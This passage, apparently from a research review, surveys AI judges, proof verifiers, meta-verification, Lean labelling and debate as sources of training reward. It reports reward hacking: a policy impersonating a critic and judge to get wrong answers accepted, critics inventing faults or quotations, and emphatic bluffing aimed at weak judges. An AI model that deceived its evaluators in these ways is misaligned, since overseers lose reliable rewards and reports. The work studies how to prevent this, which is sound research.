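A judge could instead commit to requirements before reading any response. If a tenant asks how to recover a deposit, the judge can first write down the legal deadline and the documents the tenant needs. A response with the wrong deadline then fails on that point, however confident it sounds. ReVeR's rubric writer already works from the request alone, so a response cannot influence its criteria. But the judge still has to decide, after reading the response, whether the advice is clear and suits the tenant's situation. A policy can learn to influence that decision, as policies did with the rubric-based judge at Meta and Yale. The bound on false positives does not apply here because it depends on an exact match. Zhou leaves committed rubrics and tests for open-ended work to future research.

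Committing to notes about the responses is riskier. Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 compare 1,500 pairs of answers. In one version, the judge listed criteria and evidence and gave its verdict in the same step. In the other, it wrote down the evidence first, and a second step chose the winner from those notes, without the question or the answers. With separate steps, agreement with human preferences fell from 76.0% to 71.7% for Claude and from 75.6% to 70.0% for GPT-5, and the verdicts depended more on which answer came first. Tapwal and colleagues had found that a similar procedure protected a small judge from misleading labels. Notes exclude irrelevant information, but they also omit details that matter, which the judge can no longer look up. Singh recommends keeping the original answers available. Singh's judges wrote their notes after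 reading both answers, so the study did not test independent commitment.

Self-checking can improve a judge of open-ended work for a while. In *RECURSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter judge to assess responses against given rubrics. A copy of the judge, updated at every step, graded the judge's reasoning, and that grade was the only reward. When the copy answered yes or no on each criterion, as the judge did, the reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698 but the judge's accuracy stayed at 73%. Training had made both more likely to answer "yes". When the copy instead gave a single grade from 0 to 4, accuracy rose along with the reward.

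That improvement did not last. People had verified the labels for a set of 100 difficult prompts, and the judge's accuracy on it was still rising when training ended at step 200:

| Test | Before training | Step chosen for stopping | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult criteria | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| All criteria, same kind of task | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Medical conversations | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
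| Summaries (correlation with human ratings) | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

Liu and colleagues chose a stopping point around step 130 by combining the judge's accuracy on the difficult prompts with a measure of how closely the copy's grades matched human-verified ones. After that point, the grades became less reliable even though the judge kept improving on the difficult prompts. The training reward contained no human labels, but Liu and colleagues still needed the 100 human-checked prompts to know when to stop.

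## How did proof checking reduce the need for human labels?

A judge can test a numerical answer by solving the problem itself and comparing the results. Proofs are harder to compare because two correct proofs of the same theorem may share almost no lines, and an invalid step can lead to a true conclusion. Experts can find such steps, but their time is expensive. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model to both write and check proofs. Experts scored the first proofs and critiques, but models did all the labelling in the last two rounds of training.

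### Expert scores and invented faults

The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems, and an existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them several times. Mathematicians scored a random sample of the proofs. They gave 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with small errors or missing details, and 0 for a fatal error or gap.

From these scores, a verifier learned by reinforcement learning. It reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, then lists the faults it finds and gives one of the same three scores. Its first reward was

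$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (1 - |s' - s|)$$

where $s$ is the experts' score and $s'$ the verifier's. $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the critique has the required parts and 0 otherwise.

As with other outcome supervision, the verifier could get the full reward on a flawed proof by guessing the right score and inventing faults to justify it. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the experts scored it 0. A verifier that points out the division gets a reward of 1, but so does a verifier that scores the proof 0 because of an imaginary mistake in a valid induction. Anyone who used the second critique to repair the proof would change the wrong step.

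### Checking the faults themselves

Shao and colleagues' remedy is meta-verification, a second judgement on whether the faults in a critique exist and justify its score. Experts scored a set of the verifier's critiques as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a meta-verifier learned to predict these scores. Its verdict then became a factor in the verifier's reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

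Here $R_{\text{score}}$ is the old comparison with the experts' score. For the proof with the faulty division, the new reward separates critiques that the old one treated alike:

| Critique | Verifier's score | Old reward | Meta-verifier's score | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| names the division | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| names the division and an invented fault | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| names only an invented fault | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
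| finds no fault | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row follows from the meta-verifier's instructions, which are to accept a critique that reports no faults even if the proof contains obvious errors. Only the experts' score penalises a critique for missing errors. A critique that names one fatal error and misses three others can therefore still earn full marks. The meta-verifier's task is easier than searching a proof for errors, because it only has to check specific claims.

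With the new reward, the average quality score of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before. However, the meta-verifier assigned these quality scores, and its scores were also part of the training reward, so the increase shows that the verifier learned to write critiques the meta-verifier rates highly. The new critiques probably contain fewer invented faults, but experts would have to rate them to establish how many fewer.

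*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides more independent evidence, from a small test, that rewarding sound reasons also improves a verifier's verdicts. The researchers trained one verifier on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and reasons, using a meta-verifier that could see an expert's analysis of each proof. On 94 held-out proofs, the verifier trained on verdicts alone rejected 67.3% of the invalid ones, and the one also trained on reasons rejected 72.1%. Both accepted about 66% of the valid ones. The whole project required about 2,000 expert annotations, so this version of the method saves less human work than DeepSeek's.

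### Rewarding honest self-assessment

DeepSeek used the verifier's scores as the reward for a proof generator. When the researchers asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found faults. This is the familiar weakness of self-verification. They therefore added a reward for the self-assessment:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

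$R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_Z$ is high if the generator gives its proof the same score as the verifier does and the faults it admits are real. For responses in the required format, the formula gives these rewards:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, no faults | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, names a real fault | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1, no faults | 0.50 |
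| 0 | 0, names a real fault | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1, no faults | 0.00 |

The generator gets some reward for admitting a fatal fault in its proof, but much more for repairing it. This encourages it to look for faults and fix as many as it can before it answers.

The reward for honesty depends on the verifier being right. If a proof contains a fatal error that the verifier misses, a generator that rates the proof as perfect earns 1. A generator that reports the error and gives itself 0 earns only 0.76 because its score disagrees with the verifier's, so training discourages the more honest answer.

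With a large search, the finished model completely solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, according to human experts. The search began with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 critiques of each proof, or 4,096 critiques per problem before the first revision.

These results do not show how much the reward for self-assessment contributed. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) largely copied DeepSeek's reward for a proof generator but set the weight on self-assessment to zero. Their system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold. It used separate critiques to select and revise proofs, and one of its three models had learned from examples that included self-assessments. A generator apparently doesn't need a reward for honest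 self-assessment to write strong proofs, as long as something else checks them.

### Labels without annotators

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new labelled proofs to learn from. At first, experts labelled them with the help of several model-written critiques of each proof. The researchers noticed that more critiques caught more real faults, and that the experts' remaining task, reviewing the reported faults, was the one the meta-verifier had learned. They turned this into a rule:

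1. The verifier writes $n$ independent critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that reports a fault, the meta-verifier gives $m$ verdicts. The critique is valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If at least $k$ valid critiques give the lowest score that any critique gave, that score becomes the label.
4. If the checks confirm no fault at all, the label is 1.
5. In any other case, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

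For example, suppose $n$ is 8, $m$ is 5 and $k$ is 2. Six critiques give a proof a score of 1, and two give it 0 because it leaves out a case. Each of those two critiques counts as valid if at least three of its five verdicts confirm the omission. If both are valid, the proof gets a 0. If neither is valid, it gets a 1. If only one is valid, the proof goes to an expert or is discarded.

Majority voting would have given this proof a 1, by six critiques to two. DeepSeek's rule lets a minority of critiques decide the score because one real gap invalidates a proof, however many checks miss it. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. Majority voting hardly improved their verifier, but rejecting a proof if any check found a fault improved it steadily as they added checks.

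In the last two rounds of training, the rule replaced human annotation entirely. Shao and colleagues write that its labels agreed well with experts' in quality checks, but they give no figure. A low score requires a specific fault that other checks confirm, whereas a score of 1 means only that the checks found no such fault.

### Eight checks and shared blind spots

If one check finds a fault with probability 0.3, it misses the fault with probability 0.7. Eight independent checks all miss it with probability

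$$0.7^8 \approx 0.058$$

Weak checks could therefore add up to a strong one. But the calculation assumes that each new check has the same 30% chance even after the others have failed, and checks by the same model are unlikely to meet this condition. Suppose instead that the model can never see 20% of all faults and finds each of the others with probability 0.375. A single check still finds 30% of faults on average (0.8 × 0.375). Eight checks now miss

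$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.625^8 \approx 0.22$$

of them, nearly four times as many as before, and no number of further checks can bring the figure below 0.2.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, derives a more general formula, in which some faults are harder to see than others. If the chance of missing a fault varies according to a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, all $k$ checks miss it with probability

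$$m_k = \prod_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{a+j}{a+b+j}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{a+b+1}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same faulty proof. With an average miss rate of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.3, eight checks miss 27% of faults and 64 checks still miss about 7%. Under independence, 64 checks would miss one fault in eight billion. The later checks add little because the faults that survive the first few are mostly the ones this verifier finds hard to see.

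Tests on real proofs show that such checks are far from independent. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) had one model review each solution to a set of university-level problems eight times, with access to a reference solution. A solution passed only if no review found an error. Experts who could not see the reviews then judged 600 solutions and rejected an estimated 8.7% of those that had passed.

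The reviews mostly agreed, with 42.3% of solutions passing all eight and 31.8% passing none. The published figures imply that about 7% of the solutions that experts rejected had passed every review. Even on generous assumptions about the solutions with mixed reviews, a single review would miss about 32% of bad solutions, and eight independent reviews would all miss only about 0.01%. Some of the 7% may reflect different standards, since two experts agreed on only 89.4% of the solutions they both judged, but disagreement among experts cannot plausibly explain the difference between 7% and 0.01%.

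Using different models helps more than repeating the same check. Moshkov and colleagues tested several acceptance rules on 300 proofs, using a jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the standard for correctness. Eight checks by their strictest model accepted 4.5% of the incorrect proofs. Adding eight checks by a second model lowered this to 1.1%, but eight more by a third, more lenient model didn't lower it further. One proof passed all 24 checks even though it relied on an invalid symmetry argument and its conclusion has a counterexample.

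The jury made mistakes too. It and the system's own verifier both estimated the IMO entry at about 32 points out of 42, while the official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from two problems on which both had given too much credit. The error was small, but comparing the models with each other would not have revealed it.

DeepSeek's rule is exposed to this problem because the improved verifier learned both to find faults and to review them. A fault that the model cannot detect appears in none of the critiques, so meta-verification has nothing to confirm. The proof gets a 1, and the next verifier learns to treat it as correct. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving research-level results, reports that a model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs even when it wrote and checked them in separate calls. The system's developers switched to a more independent verifier.

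### Good proofs that fail

Adding checks also gives a verifier more chances to reject a correct proof. The two-model panel that accepted only 1.1% of incorrect proofs in Moshkov and colleagues' test also rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Many of the test proofs were unusually hard to judge, so this rejection rate would be lower on ordinary proofs. Moshkov and colleagues could be this strict because rejected proofs could still be revised. In a labelling system, the same rule would label most of these correct proofs as wrong, and the next verifier would be trained on those labels.

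Some of the rejections are for errors that don't exist. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), prompts designed to make small models find more errors led them to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs. Huang and colleagues examined proofs that human graders had marked as correct but a strict verifier had rejected. For a small Qwen3 model, 18 of 20 rejections were based on misunderstandings.

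It is sensible to review each reported fault, as DeepSeek's rule does. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an agent that checks a proof step by step and must confirm a flaw before reporting it. The agent caught the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of 11 valid ones. It did not accept the other three because they relied on unstated conventions. General-purpose models that judged the same proofs missed the flaws and reported nonexistent gaps in valid arguments. The sample of 21 proofs is tiny, but the results are consistent with the larger studies.

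Human labels also contain mistakes. When GPT-5 was the strict verifier, 9 of the 20 rejections that Huang and colleagues examined pointed to critical errors that the graders had missed, and only two made no sense. A strong model's disagreement with a human label can therefore be a reason to recheck the proof.

### The work that people still did

DeepSeek's experts did much of their work before the automatic labelling began. They wrote separate rubrics for proofs and critiques, and scored the first proofs and the critiques that the meta-verifier learned from. Later, they checked the quality of the automatic labels and graded the final competition proofs. People had also written the contest problems. The models took over the repeated labelling of new proofs, applying standards that experts had already set out in rubrics and examples.

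### An audit instead of full annotation

In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people check only samples of the model-labelled proofs. Three models gave five verdicts on every proof, and only proofs with five matching verdicts stayed in the data. The researchers grouped the proofs by combination of problem source, prompting method and generating model. People then audited each group in three rounds, covering about 0.5%, 1% and 2.5% of it, with at least 30 proofs per group. To be kept, a group's labels had to match the human labels in at least 75%, 80% and 90% of cases in the three rounds respectively.

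Of 30 groups, 18 passed, with an average agreement of 94.3%. The other 12 failed even though the models were unanimous on every label in them. These failures could not be detected from the models' verdicts, so more voting could not have replaced the audit. The accepted labels still contain errors, about 1 in 18 if the average agreement holds for the whole set. Requiring unanimity also removed many of the proofs that are hardest to judge.

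The audit took less than 100 hours, compared with a rough estimate of 1,200 or more for labelling all 20,904 examples by hand. In a separate task, annotators had spent about 90 hours on 864 proofs, or roughly 104 hours per thousand. Yang and colleagues cautiously assumed 50 hours per thousand, which gives 1,045 hours rather than 1,200. About 5,800 of the examples would also have needed little checking, because they were official solutions, material based on graded student work, or deliberately worthless answers. Labelling the other 15,076 would take about 750 hours at the assumed rate and 1,570 at the measured one, so the audit saved roughly 85% to 95% of the work.

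The resulting verifiers are accurate for their size. On 238 human-labelled proofs, the 32-billion-parameter version was right 82.4% of the time, ahead of GPT-5-mini (74.6%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (74.5%), two of the models that had labelled its training data. Compared with an 8-billion-parameter verifier trained on about 3,000 human-labelled proofs, ProofVerifier's 8-billion-parameter version did better on one test and worse on another. It led by 76.8% to 64.6% on Yang and colleagues' own test, but trailed by 75.7% to 82.0% on the benchmark that came with the human-labelled proofs. ProofVerifier's larger and more cheaply labelled training set didn't make up for the mismatch between its training proofs and the proofs in that benchmark.

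Yang and colleagues reward only the verdict. A second model filters out repetitive or malformed reasoning, but it does not check the mathematics. ProofVerifier could therefore learn to invent faults, as DeepSeek's first verifier could.

### Formal checking in Lean

A proof assistant offers a much stronger guarantee than any written critique. Lean, a widely used one, checks proofs written in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a confident tone or a familiar-looking argument doesn't affect the result. A policy that writes its proofs in Lean can therefore train without a model as judge. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses whether Lean accepts the whole proof as one reward and Lean's feedback on each step as another.

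Lean's guarantee covers only the formal text. Somebody has to translate the theorem and the proof into Lean, which cannot check whether the translation means the same as the original. A written critique can be wrong, but it applies to ordinary mathematical prose and can explain how a mistake affects the rest of the argument.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to label the steps of ordinary proofs. A Claude model writes each step twice, once in English and once in Lean, without seeing whether the Lean version works. The method labels every step before the first Lean failure as correct, and the failed step and everything after it as incorrect. This produced 152,005 labelled steps in 10,634 proofs with no human annotation.

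A failure in Lean often doesn't show that the mathematics is wrong, because the model may have had the right idea and written the wrong command. A second model call therefore separates mathematical errors from formal ones. Claude Opus 5 then checked 99 proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed only 1 of the 52 labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. The researchers removed the types of failure that were usually formal. Even in the two largest types they kept, Claude judged 13 of 30 sampled steps to be sound. Lean's acceptance is therefore a far more reliable label for the English proof than its rejection, and the negative labels still depend heavily on a model's judgment.

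A 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on labels from Lean beat one trained on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels, on four of five benchmarks. On Hard2Verify, a set of difficult competition proofs, it scored 72.8 compared with 63.1. The verifier trained on human labels did better on ProcessBench, 83.0 to 74.9, where the solutions are short and resemble those in PRM800K. The two training sets differ in the kind of mathematics they contain as well as in their labels, so the comparison does not show that Lean's labels are better than a person's would be for the same proof.

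## Does an opposing critic help a weaker judge?

DeepSeek's method lowers a critic's reward when another model finds that the critic invented a fault. In debate, by contrast, one model defends an answer, another is rewarded for getting a judge to reject it, and the judge decides after reading both. The critic is free to make false objections, so the judge has to tell them from sound ones. The judge can be a person or a model, and the method is meant to work even when the judge is less capable than the debaters. That would suit a developer training its strongest model, who has no stronger one to use as a judge.

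### Origins in debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). They assumed that refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly. Suppose a solution has forty steps, too many for the judge to follow, and the critic objects that step 17 gives 17 × 24 as 418. The judge can check this with one multiplication, which gives 408. If the critic attacks a correct step, the same kind of check counts against the critic, so a solver that expects these checks does best by giving a correct solution.

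The argument holds only if the critic can reduce the dispute to something the judge can check, and the judge then checks it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, warn that on some questions the best arguments from both sides may be too complex for the judge to understand.

### Critiques as help for human evaluators

Critiques can also help people outside a formal debate. Saunders and colleagues (2022) had models point out inaccuracies and missing information in summaries. Evaluators who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than they did unassisted, according to *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of annotated errors for research on oversight.

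OpenAI then trained CriticGPT to find bugs in model-written code. McAleese and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that, on code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. But they reported bugs that did not exist, which could mislead a reviewer into rejecting good code. Adding a human reviewer reduced these false reports, and the pair caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone.

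A judge who accepts every point in a critique will find more real flaws but also believe more invented ones, so finding more flaws does not always lead to better verdicts. Studies of debate therefore usually measure how often the judge reaches the right answer.

### Experiments with human judges

The first such studies had mixed results. Short debates about difficult reading passages did not help human judges. Michael and colleagues got better results with skilled human debaters, who could read a text that the judges could not see. In their study, debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debates between language models also helped weaker judges when only the debaters had the text.

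Consultancy is a weak baseline in these studies because the adviser has to defend a wrong answer half the time. A real assistant would normally argue for its own answer, a setup that Recchia and colleagues (2025) call open consultancy in *Confirmation bias*. They tested several simple kinds of help for people judging questions outside their knowledge and found no overall advantage. They also knew of no published test in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a current frontier model as the adviser.

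The largest recent test is slightly more favourable to debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about obscure scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Each participant chose between two statements, read an exchange, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

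| What the judges read | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One adviser arguing for one statement | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, with answers combined by vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The individual judges improved by 16 points after a debate, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.028). But they started ten points lower than the people who heard one adviser, and the final scores, 57.6% after a debate and 48.8% after one adviser, differed by much less than the gains did. The percentages correspond to groups of about 90 and 80 people, too few to establish a difference of that size. The debate group's score is also not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The debates did correct false beliefs, but a developer could not rely on labels of this quality.

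The judges' confidence was some guide to which labels to keep. Across the debate conditions that Carro and colleagues pooled, judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time. They made up only about 28% of the total, so a developer who used only their labels would have to collect nearly four judgements for each one kept.

### Judges that stop checking

Model judges are cheaper than people, but debate did not reliably help them. On the same questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing. In a debate, equally capable advocates argue for the right and wrong answers, and a weak judge may be unable to tell which one to believe.

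Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, identify two conditions for a critic to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to verify rather than testimony to summarise. Neither condition held in two of their model pairings. The critic was about as good as the judge at classifying answers, and adding it reduced the judge's rate of verifying claims by tens of percentage points. A critic can therefore make a verdict worse even when it tries to be accurate, because the judge relies on it instead of checking the claims itself.

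### Training with a critic at Google DeepMind

These experiments used debate to question models that had finished training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead used debate to supply the reward during training by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller, frozen model. Both worked on competition-style mathematics problems. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, so neither the policy nor the judge saw them. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The policy's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and soon overtook it.

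Each debate had four steps:

1. The policy, acting as solver, reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. The same policy, acting as critic, reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward is $r$, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is $1-r$.

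If six of the eight votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The solver and critic share one network, which training updates for both roles. In the comparison runs, the judge read the solution without a critique. Another run replaced the judge with a program that compared answers with the correct ones.

| Source of reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
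|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Using correct answers gave a peak 4.7 points higher than using the judge alone, and debate closed 2.1 points of that gap, or about 45%. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate had a higher peak than the judge alone, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

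### Accuracy after the peak

The larger difference came later in training. With the judge alone, accuracy rose, peaked and then fell while the reward kept increasing. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak. To follow what happened to the judge, the researchers compared its verdicts with the correct answers using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{p(1-p)}}$$

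As before, TPR and FPR are the fractions of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, $a$ is the share of all answers that are right, and $p$ is the share that the judge accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts have nothing to do with correctness scores 0. The measure is useful because simple accuracy can hide a failing judge. Take 100 solutions of which 70 are right:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
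|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 84% | 0.61 |
| After hacking | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 72% | 0.20 |

In this example, the judge still judges 72% of solutions correctly after hacking, mainly because most solutions are correct. It has almost stopped distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones, as the MCC shows. In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

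Lasting accuracy matters more than two extra points at the peak because a developer normally cannot tell when accuracy peaks. Without correct answers to compare with, the developer can see only the reward, which rises both before and after the policy starts to exploit it. Finding a good stopping point for RECURSE, the self-graded judge, required 100 human-checked prompts. The stopping point matters less when a method stays accurate as training continues.

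The critic may not account for all of this stability. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only about half of each batch to train the solver. These changes slowed the solver's learning, which would delay hacking even if the critic did nothing. The critic does seem to have helped, since the peak was higher and the late solutions lacked the tricks that the judge alone had rewarded. But measuring how much of the stability came from the critic would require a run without the critic in which the solver learned equally slowly.

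### How the policy fooled the judge without a critic

In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The policy assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch and answered 128. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 in the morning, or might receive it after typing several others, so the correct total is 704.

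The policy then wrote the critic's and judge's parts into its solution, stating that the critic "can't find flaws" and that the logic was clean, although this run had no critic. The real judge repeated the policy's reasoning, called it sound and accepted the answer. About 90% of solutions contained this kind of impersonation by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

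With a real critic, the policy did not develop these habits, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed. When the judge instead saw two solutions side by side, the policy hacked that setup even faster than the ordinary one, so a second text is not enough by itself to prevent hacking.

Kenton and colleagues also believe that the critic has to train alongside the solver, because preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than runs without one. A study by Gould and colleagues (2026), which imitated training by selecting the best of several outputs, suggests otherwise. According to Kenton and colleagues, adding a critic improved accuracy in that study, but optimising the critic added little.

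### A reward for bluffing

The critic's default instructions were to confirm a correct solution and to object only to errors that changed the answer. But its reward favoured always objecting, because a false objection could raise the reward and never lower it. If the critic confirms a correct solution and all eight votes go to the solver, the critic gets 0. If it invents a fault and sways two votes, it gets 0.25. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. It behaved the same way when instructed to give the strongest evidence against the solution.

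Telling the solver to give convincing wrong answers had just as little lasting effect. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver's accuracy recovered to a similar peak, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a deliberate mistake.

Some of the critic's objections were excellent. In one problem, the solver had to find a minimum that depended on the sum of three positive numbers whose product is 1. It found a lower limit for that sum, about 3.62, and calculated the answer as if the sum could reach it. The critic objected, in about 80 words, that no three positive numbers meeting the conditions have that sum. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed and rejected the solution.

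Other objections were bluffs. In a problem about a geometric sequence, the critic claimed that a correct solution was inconsistent in how it handled a first term of zero. The judge checked the derivation and dismissed the objection. In both cases, the verdict therefore depended largely on the judge's own checking, as Elasky and colleagues' second condition would predict.

A critic that can identify correct solutions can still fail to convince the judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and used correct answers to train the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when its reward depended only on its own verdict, but it improved slowly when its reward depended on bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have stuck too closely to its initial judgment, or its votes may have been too erratic for the critic to learn from.

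The debate rules added to the difficulty because only the final answer counted. A critic could prove that a step was invalid without proving the answer wrong, since bad reasoning sometimes leads to a correct number. The judge then had to work out the answer itself, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

In a post that shares the paper's title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend letting the critic lie. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. After training, the developer keeps only the solver's first response and discards the rest of the debate, so in their view a dishonest critique does no harm as long as the solver learns to write correct solutions. But the critiques from such a system are not assessments of the solutions, and someone who read them to learn why a solution earned its reward would often be misled.

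### Word limits

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. The judge tended to favour long critiques whatever they contained, so the critic could win by writing more. When a critic wins against correct and incorrect solutions alike, the solver's reward no longer favours correct ones. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the solver's accuracy collapsed.

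The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a larger penalty the further a critique ran over. Private reasoning remained unlimited, so the critic could search for errors at length but had to report them briefly. All three limits kept the solver's accuracy stable. At 150 words, though, the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a critic will probably learn to hack the judge unless something restricts it.

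Short critiques are easier for people to read, and Carro and colleagues also limited their debaters to 100 words per turn to keep people's attention. But a word limit removes explanation along with padding. The critique of the minimum problem asserted that the solver's limit was unattainable because a certain cubic equation has only one real root there, but it did not show why. A reader could have checked the point with one more step. At that limit the three numbers would all have to be equal, and since their product is 1, each would be 1 and their sum would be 3, not 3.62. The judge worked this out itself. A person who couldn't do the algebra would have had to trust the critic, whose reward encouraged it to sound certain.

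A word limit makes complicated errors especially hard to report. A fault that depends on two distant parts of a long solution may need several paragraphs to explain, so a critic with 100 words will do better to attack something simpler. Over many problems, this could teach the critic to overlook faults that are hard to describe and teach the solver that it can make them without being penalized. Brown-Cohen and Kenton share the first part of this worry, that the limit may suppress substantive critiques and let subtle flaws through.

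One possible remedy is to have the critic write a longer explanation for people and hide it from the judge. The explanation wouldn't affect the reward, so the critic would gain nothing by padding it or by keeping it accurate. It would therefore need a separate check of whether the faults it describes exist, like the one DeepSeek used for proofs.

### A weaker judge and a reply

The researchers also limited how much of its own checking the judge could do, by switching off its private reasoning and restricting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words. The critic responded by inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, often in capital letters, and the judge was easily swayed.

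The weaker judge's verdicts were most reliable when the solver could reply to the critique, less reliable with a critique alone, and least reliable with neither. The solver's accuracy followed the same order. With a reply, accuracy nearly matched what the full-strength judge had achieved with a critique alone. In preliminary tests, the full-strength judge gained nothing from the reply, presumably because it could already dismiss most bluffs.

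The solver's replies were not well reasoned, and it also learned to use bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics than it had without a reply. In one case, the critique vaguely pointed the judge to a derivative, and the solver's reply called the derivative standard and the critique baseless. The judge correctly accepted the solution. An exchange like this can help a judge reach the right verdict even if a human reader would learn little from it.

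### Higher accuracy with misleading critiques

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment and found that the critic misled the judge much more. Their solver became more accurate on mathematics problems during training, and when the judge was weak, it improved more with a critic than without one. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed that a solution looked correct, then attacked it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

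Several differences in design may explain why Kenton and colleagues' judge held up better:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B |
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reasoning at length | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | hard for the policy at the start | mostly solved at the start |
| Private reasoning | no tight limit | at most 768 tokens |
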